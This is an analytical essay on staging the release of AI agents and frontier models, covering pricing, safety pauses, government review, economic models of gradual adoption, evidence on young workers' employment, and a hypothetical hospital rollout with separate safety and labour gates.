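OpenAI used price to stage the release of its personal agents, called Dots, which work on standing assignments between chats, such as watching an internet bill or looking for apartments. From September 2026 an individual needed a Pro subscription to use one, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan in November and opened them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The company attributed the change to improved efficiency (Forlini,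 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots use a lot of computing power, and the high price limited the number of users until OpenAI could serve more of them cheaply.

Releasing an agent first to people who pay $100 a month gives the company some useful months of experience with a smaller group. But these people are probably more skilled and more forgiving than the next million users, so their experience is a poor guide to what those users will do. OpenAI adds a second control on individual actions. According to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can, for instance, prepare a refund request, but sends it only when the user approves. This resembles Utah's first stage, except that the supervisor is an untrained user, who may start clicking "approve" without reading.

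On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had stopped general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety measures keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei may extend the delay if safety work falls short by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

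Anthropic's gate clearly concerns whether people can use a model for things like hacking, but the company itself judges when the filters are good enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the measures are a step in the right direction but don't go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

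The US government has been involved in model releases since June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving it access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. The same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information, a technology news site. Outsiders therefore can't tell what tests a model has to pass.

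### Whether any of the gates counts jobs

None of the gates with public conditions includes a measure of job losses. Utah's companies report agreement rates, hard stops, complaints and how often the system hands a patient to a human. The state's application form includes questions about effects on the cost of care, access and equity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that using the healthcare workforce efficiently was "a huge concern". He was worried about a shortage of clinicians, as were the radiologists' professional bodies in Britain.

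Amodei (2026) treats jobs as a risk, listing "serious economic disruption" alongside loss of control and misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But none of the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is about employment. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

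Before release, a developer can test whether a model will help someone break into a computer, but not whether an insurer will use it to close a claims department, because that is the insurer's decision and it may not have been made yet. So a model's release may be the wrong point at which to apply checks meant to protect jobs.

### Why uncertain harm argues for going slowly

The best-known economic argument for gradual release is in Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which models an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at some unknown date, do damage in every sector that has switched, and leave some of them unable to switch back.

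Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely to exist. Call the initial probability of the danger μ₀ and the yearly rate at which a real danger produces a disaster λ. After t quiet years, the probability that the danger is real has fallen to:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Suppose the danger has an even chance of being real and, if real, would strike about once in five years, so λ is 0.2. The risk of disaster in the coming year is then 10% at the start, 5.4% after five quiet years and 2.4% after ten. Under a much simplified version of the rule, a sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the yearly risk times the damage. If the damage equals five years of gains, the sector should switch at once. If it equals 20 years of gains, the sector should wait five and a half years, and if it equals 40, nearly ten years.

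The example leaves out growth and discounting, but it shows why Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path of adoption is gradual, usually slow at first and then faster. Their result depends on adoption being hard to reverse. If every sector could switch back the day after a disaster, the damage would be small and there would be little reason to wait.

"Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that when damages are large and grow with a technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster progress makes the technology more valuable to use today, but it also raises the amount that a disaster would destroy. Firms adopt too fast if they don't bear all the damage. A single tax or rule for every sector helps but usually can't fully correct this, because it slows a call centre as much as a hospital.

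The best pace of release depends heavily on how people learn about harms. The main model assumes that a year with few users provides as much reassurance as a year with many, so society can learn by waiting and gives up little. That assumption suits dangers that outside researchers or other countries can discover, but not driverless trucks, which build a safety record only by driving. By contrast, Joshua Gans finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when they can reverse it. He also finds that in many situations, rules applied after harm has occurred, especially liability, work better than restrictions in advance.

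A small first stage fits both arguments because it produces evidence from real use and limits the damage a disaster can do. Liability works well for Utah's acne patients, who can sue, but it doesn't help workers whose employers lawfully replace them with AI, and it can't make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe.

Acemoglu and Lensman had misuse in mind, but job losses can be irreversible too. A firm that dismisses experienced staff too soon can often hire them back, as Klarna found. But a profession that takes on no beginners for five years will lack experienced people a decade later, a shortage that no company can quickly fix by hiring.

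### What agents change

An agent that drafts letters, checks invoices, books travel and writes code affects dozens of occupations at once. Waschik and colleagues could model long-haul trucking because they knew roughly who did the work and how many trucks the factories would produce. Nobody has equivalent figures for a general-purpose agent. OpenAI extended Dots from its more expensive plans to every Plus subscriber worldwide in about three months, a period in which fewer than 3% of long-haul drivers would leave their occupation. If an agent displaced workers as fast as its maker can release it, attrition would absorb almost none of the job losses.

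Employers adopt agents more slowly than developers release them. Most have to connect an agent to their records, decide who answers for its mistakes and rearrange the work around it, which can take years. This gives governments more time than they would have if employers adopted agents at launch. It also means the job losses will happen one office at a time, with no single event to protest about.

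Agents also change faster than evidence about them can be gathered. The Swedish breast-screening trial took nearly five years, and its software was out of date before the last results appeared. A developer may replace the model inside an agent every few weeks, and approval of the old version is then weak evidence about the new one. Truck software changes as well, but the road, the brakes and the traffic stay roughly the same, so a safety case carries over more easily from one version to the next.

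### The youngest workers

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among workers at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same firms, so a company's general troubles can't explain the gap. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this fall. The losses were mostly where people used AI to do tasks outright, and there were none where people used it mainly as an aid.

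In August 2026 the three published a follow-up, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. By then, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

French evidence is partly consistent with this. The Banque de France, France's central bank, reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without a visible drop in headcount. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people replaces 150 leavers a year, 50 of them with young recruits. If it cuts its young recruits by a fifth, ten fewer young people get jobs there each year, but its headcount falls by only 1% in a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

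Canada's evidence fits the AI explanation less well. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy would produce that pattern even without AI. The American comparison already allows for a general slowdown, so the Canadian result doesn't refute it. But American firms may have cut junior posts in exposed occupations for other reasons, such as having hired too many programmers in 2021. AI has probably reduced openings for young Americans in some occupations, though the 19% figure may well overstate the reduction.

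### People who were never hired

A graduate who wasn't hired because of an AI agent can't be identified the way a laid-off truck driver can. Suppose an insurer that usually recruits 30 graduates from 3,000 applicants takes 24 this year because agents now do some of the work. Each applicant's chance falls from 1% to 0.8%. Six more people would have been hired without the agents, but nobody can tell which of the 2,976 rejected applicants they are.

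Like the motorists whom a driverless truck would have saved, the six don't know what they missed, and they can't claim compensation or complain to a reporter. They have no union, because unions represent people who already have the job. A union may even trade beginners' places for its members' security. The Pacific dock agreement of 1960, for example, protected registered men and offered nothing to those who might have been hired after them.

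People who start their careers in a weak job market lose earnings, though usually less than laid-off workers do. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian graduates who entered the labour market in a recession. These graduates earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. Everyone who graduated that year shared the losses, including those who found work.

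The politics of AI agents may differ from the politics of self-driving trucks. Truck drivers could point to their own jobs, and the Teamsters could sue the state. With agents, a few makers gain a great deal, while the losses are spread among job applicants in every city. James Q. Wilson called this client politics, in which the few who benefit usually win. Even a large loss of entry-level jobs would then do little to slow the rollout.

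### Proposals to make the losses visible

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act makes most employers with 100 or more staff give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In March 2025 New York State added a question to its version of the notice, asking whether automation had contributed. None of the employers that filed in the first months said that it had. The question costs almost nothing, so there's little reason to remove it, but the answers will be unreliable. A company that fears bad publicity will blame the economy, while one that sells AI, as Salesforce does, has a reason to credit its product. The notices also leave out small layoffs, which the law doesn't cover, and jobs that were never filled.

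In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired and retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. The count of positions left unfilled would capture cases like Salesforce, where managers stopped replacing support engineers.

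Managers would find it hard to explain why hiring did not happen. A firm that grows by 20% without adding staff may never have opened a vacancy that it could report as unfilled, and a start-up run by five people and a set of agents has no earlier workforce to compare itself with. Asking employers for facts instead of reasons would work better. They know how many people they hired, in which occupations and at what ages, and which teams use agents. Statisticians could then compare similar employers, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with payroll records. This reporting would take companies some time and disclose a little about their plans, but it wouldn't delay the deployment of agents.

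Advance notice of layoffs gives people time to look for work while they are still paid, and it lets a union ask whether the software can do the job. Sixty more days of pay is worth about a tenth of the average earnings loss that Davis and von Wachter found among laid-off workers. The main argument against longer notice is that it makes permanent staff more expensive to dismiss, so employers may hire fewer of them, and beginners would suffer first. Notice also doesn't help people who were never hired. But it needn't delay deployment, since an employer can start using an agent on the day it gives notice.

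A legislature can bar agents from certain kinds of work. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administration. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports different rules for different sectors when the potential damage differs. Lawmakers could also use such limits to protect jobs, which would do the most harm in therapy, where patients may need the agent.

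Some patients in Utah's renewal pilot got help at night or in their own language, according to feedback the state received. Nolla estimates that about one in three Americans live far from adequate health care. If an agent like this would prevent ten deaths a year across a state, banning it for a year would cost $142 million, at $14.2 million per death. A trucking layoff is estimated to cost $150,000–$700,000, so the ban would have to prevent between 200 and 950 layoffs to break even. A year's delay prevents only the layoffs that attrition would make unnecessary, about a tenth of them in trucking, so the ban would break even only if roughly 2,000 to 9,000 workers in the state faced dismissal. The objection to a ban is weaker for an agent that saves no lives, such as one that sells insurance, because lawmakers would be weighing jobs against lower prices and convenience.

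### A rollout with two gates

Officials and employers could handle safety and jobs separately, as in this hypothetical case. A hospital group processes two million prescription renewals a year and wants an agent to take over 60% of them. Its 300 clerks earn $45,000 each, and 20% of them leave every year.

| Stage | Share of renewals | What doctors do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Approve each renewal first | 3,000 renewals without a serious error |
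| 2 | 20% | Review each renewal afterwards | 60,000 renewals without a serious error |
| 3 | 60% | Review a weekly sample | Return to stage 2 after a serious error |

Passing the first gate shows with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals, and passing the second shows fewer than one in 20,000, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. Each stage takes about eight weeks. Checking the second stage's renewals at a minute each would occupy about three doctors full time. The group should also measure its clerks' errors, because a gate that allows fewer errors than the clerks make could keep out an agent that is safer than the current service.

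If the maker updated the model every two months and each update sent the agent back to stage 1, the agent would never leave that stage. The group could instead run each new version on the 60,000 stored renewals, which takes hours, and have doctors review only the cases where the new version decides differently.

The group could therefore pass the safety gates in four months, but attrition takes much longer. Even if the group stops hiring on the first day, it will have about 278 clerks when the third stage begins and need only 120. Laying off the other 158 would cost those clerks between $21 million and $104 million, using the same estimates of lost pay and lost life as for truck drivers. If the group keeps them all and waits for people to leave, it reaches 120 in just over four years. By then it will have paid $11.6 million for about 258 years of surplus work. After that it saves about $8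 million a year.

Delaying the agent until enough clerks had left would cost the same wages as deploying it now and keeping the surplus clerks, and patients would get the benefit later. The safety and labour gates should therefore be separate. A failed safety test should reduce the agent's share of the work, while a failed labour test should stop the group closing posts but let the agent continue. The surplus clerks could call patients who have stopped collecting their medicine, using the agent's records to help find them.

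Under the freeze, the group hires none of the roughly 250 clerks it would normally have hired in those four years. The plan would still pass a labour gate that counted only layoffs, because it has none. The gate therefore needs a second condition, such as 20 paid trainee places a year elsewhere in the hospitals for people without experience. These would cost $900,000 a year, about a ninth of the eventual saving. If the group didn't provide them, it would have to pay the same amount into a training fund before closing more posts.

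Checking an agent's effect on hiring takes more employers than checking it for errors, because one hospital group hires too few clerks for a modest fall to stand out. Ten groups of this size hire about 600 clerks a year. If five of them, chosen at random, started using the agent a year before the rest, officials could probably detect a 20% fall in hiring, but not a 10% fall. Patients in the other five groups would have to wait, which is justified only if the maker or the doctors can't serve all ten groups at once.

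Employers would dislike the labour gate, and some would avoid it by calling the cuts a reorganisation. A rule based on the number of posts, whatever the stated reason, would make that harder. Hospitals in a neighbouring state without the rule could cut costs sooner, though most patients wouldn't switch hospitals over it. The larger gap is that the gate doesn't cover agents that no employer deploys. If the owner of a small shop gives the bookkeeping to a $20 Dot and never advertises for a bookkeeper, there's no workforce to consult and no post to protect.
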